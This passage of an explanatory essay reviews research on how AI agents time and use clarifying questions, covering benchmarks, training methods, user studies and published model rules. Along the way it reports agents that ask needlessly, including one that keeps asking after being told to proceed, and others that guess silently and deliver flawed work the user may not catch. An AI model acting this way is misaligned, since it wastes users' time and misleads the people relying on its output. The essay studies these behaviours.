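In the short tasks, an agent that learned the goal after 10% of the work did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but by 70% learning it no longer helped. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to commitment, because nearly every action depends on the goal, while only some depend on a particular source of data, and an agent can sometimes find the data for itself.

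They also conclude that a clarification in the second half is worse than none. Their figures for program repair contradict this, since agents that received information very late still did much better than those that never received it. Perhaps it is easier to change a program than to undo a series of actions in other people's systems. The groups are small (18 to 28 combinations of task and model per row), so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast between the two kinds of work.

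In a separate experiment, three models could ask whenever they liked. Each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with something missing:

| Model | Sessions in which it asked | Average point of the first question | Sessions completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

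Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. That seems harsh, because every task lacked some information, though an agent could complete some of them without it. The timing of its questions is a clearer fault, since an agent that waits until halfway through a task to ask what the goal is has probably done much of the work on a guess.

Agents may time their questions badly partly because they can't tell what they are unsure about. An agent may have low confidence in its next step because it faces a hard choice among similar products, or because the user said only "find me a shirt." A question helps in the second case but may be useless in the first. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore had agents report at every step both their confidence in the action and how likely it was that the request lacked something essential. The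 agent asked a question when that likelihood passed a threshold.

Matsnev tested this on five models, including GPT-5.1, with shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail. The score combined the share of the agent's questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests it asked about. On the household tasks, the score was 73% higher than with a single confidence rating and 36% higher than with a single rating that the agent could look back on later. The method required no training. But real requests may be clear far more than half the time, and then the same rate of unnecessary questions would annoy many more people for each person helped.

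### Useful questions, and what models do with the answers

In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models on requests for whole games, apps and websites. The user's opening request averaged 13 tokens (roughly, words), while the complete description of what the user wanted contained 193 requirements. The model could ask questions for up to 20 rounds, then had to write its own description. It scored 1 for each requirement its description covered, 0 for each it left out, and −1 for each it contradicted.

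Chen and colleagues based their simulated users on records of real developers working with coding agents. An expert gives exact answers, a vague requester answers in broad terms, and a third type keeps changing their mind. Results for the first two were:

| Model | Useful questions, expert (%) | Useful questions, vague user (%) | Description score, expert | Description score, vague user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
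| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 15 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| GLM-5.3 | 43 | 17 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42 | 17 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 | 26 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50 | 23 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest share of useful questions, meaning those that brought out at least one requirement, but it wrote by far the best descriptions. It typically stopped questioning an expert after two or three rounds and learned an average of 1.4 requirements per round. At that rate, its questions accounted for only three or four of the 193 requirements. It must have inferred nearly all the rest from general knowledge of what such software does, and this plan inference worked better than its questions did.

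These results call for caution, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol also played the user and a language model wrote the reference descriptions. Two of the researchers checked those descriptions, but the lists may still contain only what another language model would expect. The comparison between kinds of user is still informative. With a vague user, GPT-5.6 Sol went on for 14 or 15 rounds, and 92% of its questions revealed nothing.

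A model that judges well when to ask can still answer wrongly if it can't use the reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models trained to choose between asking and answering chose correctly about 93% of the time, but only about 35% of their final answers were right. On ambiguous questions, about 16 to 20% of their final answers were right.

### Why models guess, and how to train them not to

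The usual explanation is that training leads models to guess rather than ask. Developers train them on many comparisons of single replies, made by raters or by a program that imitates raters. A reply that answers the user's question looks more helpful at that moment than one that asks something, even if asking would have led to a better answer two turns later.

Benchmarks also give models little reason to ask. Chen and colleagues point out that most coding benchmarks provide either complete instructions or vague ones with nobody to explain them, so a model gains nothing by asking. Liu and colleagues similarly object that benchmarks for agents usually reward finishing a task and therefore can't detect when an agent should have stopped. In their paired tests, a model's success on one half of a pair did not predict success on the other, so developers who improve only what the usual benchmarks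 measure shouldn't expect their models to get better at stopping when they should.

These explanations are plausible, but the best evidence for them is indirect and comes from changing the reward used to train a model. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues trained a small Llama model by rewarding each reply according to how well the whole conversation was likely to turn out, which they estimated by having a simulated user continue it for a few turns. Performance on three kinds of task, including writing documents with a user, rose by an average of 18.5%. In a trial with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%. The time saving suggests that a model can ask more questions and still be quicker to work with.

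Later methods reward each question that proves informative, as Deng and colleagues did with simulated customers. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone led models to ask about everything or to ask questions too vague to help. Their method adds a second reward that depends on whether the request was ambiguous. Without it, a model might learn to ask good questions of people whose requests were already clear.

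A model may not even need to learn to ask new questions to cope with instructions that arrive in pieces. *Found in Conversation*, another 2026 study, trained five models to wait for the whole instruction and then answer as if it had come in one message. It reports that this can largely close the gap that Laban and colleagues found. The models included small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, and the test sets had only about 100 instructions per task. The method takes few resources and is promising for users who will eventually say everything, but it does little for those who do so only when asked.

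### What questions do to the people who answer them

Nearly all of these results come from simulated users, who don't get tired, flattered or careless. *Is That Clear?* instead studied 180 people, each of whom considered three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. For half of the people, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before each recommendation. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a requirement shown beside them on the screen. For instance, someone who needed a lock installed within a week might get a plan with a two-week delivery time.

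| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

People who answered questions were more satisfied, and fewer of them asked for changes to suit their tastes. But acceptance rose almost as much for faulty recommendations as for correct ones, so people weren't getting better at telling them apart. They didn't report significantly more trust in the assistant in general, which suggests they thought this particular matter was settled.

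The effect was strongest for parts of the plan the assistant had asked about. When it had asked about the installation and the fault was also there, 60% accepted the recommendation, compared with 43% when the fault was in a part it hadn't asked about. Someone who says she would like to install the lock herself, and then sees a plan that lets her do so, may not go back to check the date. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting an answer that matches one's stated preference, and in practice the two usually occur together.

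The participants had no real apartment or lock at stake, and might have checked more carefully if they had. Even so, an assistant that has just asked about something should probably recheck that part of its answer before showing it.

### Questions in everyday work

Only 17% of participants in that experiment found that the questions took much effort. But they answered only two questions per decision, each with two options, so this doesn't settle whether questions are a burden. Users have better grounds to complain when they are vague and face 15 rounds of questions from GPT-5.6 Sol, when they have told Gemini to proceed and it asks another question, or when their agent has sat idle overnight waiting for a reply.

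When an assistant guesses silently instead of asking, the harm is harder for the user to see. Gulati and colleagues describe an agent that takes 30 actions to build a report on calendar quarters for a user who meant fiscal quarters and may see only the finished report. In the experiment with the locks and apartments, people who had been asked no questions failed to catch 39% of faulty recommendations, although the broken requirement was right beside the text. Users probably can't be relied on to find a wrong assumption in a long piece of work.

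Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports usage data from its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users were also more likely to let it work without approving each step. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching for problems.

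The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Users most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions probably supplied information that the agent should have asked for. The figures don't show how many of the agent's questions were necessary, or how many of its wrong guesses nobody caught.

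The companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. Under the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, an assistant talking with a person should ask when a request is notably unclear, but by default it should not ask when its output goes straight to another program. OpenAI has revised the document several times since. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls for interpreting instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and paying attention to goals and standards that the user hasn't stated.

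Anthropic's document also covers long tasks that nobody is watching. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so the model should look for ways to avoid it, such as asking a question and continuing with other work, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. It should be most willing to stop just before an action that could be destructive. This is sound advice for the agent with the flight, which should ask before it cancels. It would not by itself be enough for the quarterly report, where no single step is destructive and the useful time to ask is near the beginning.
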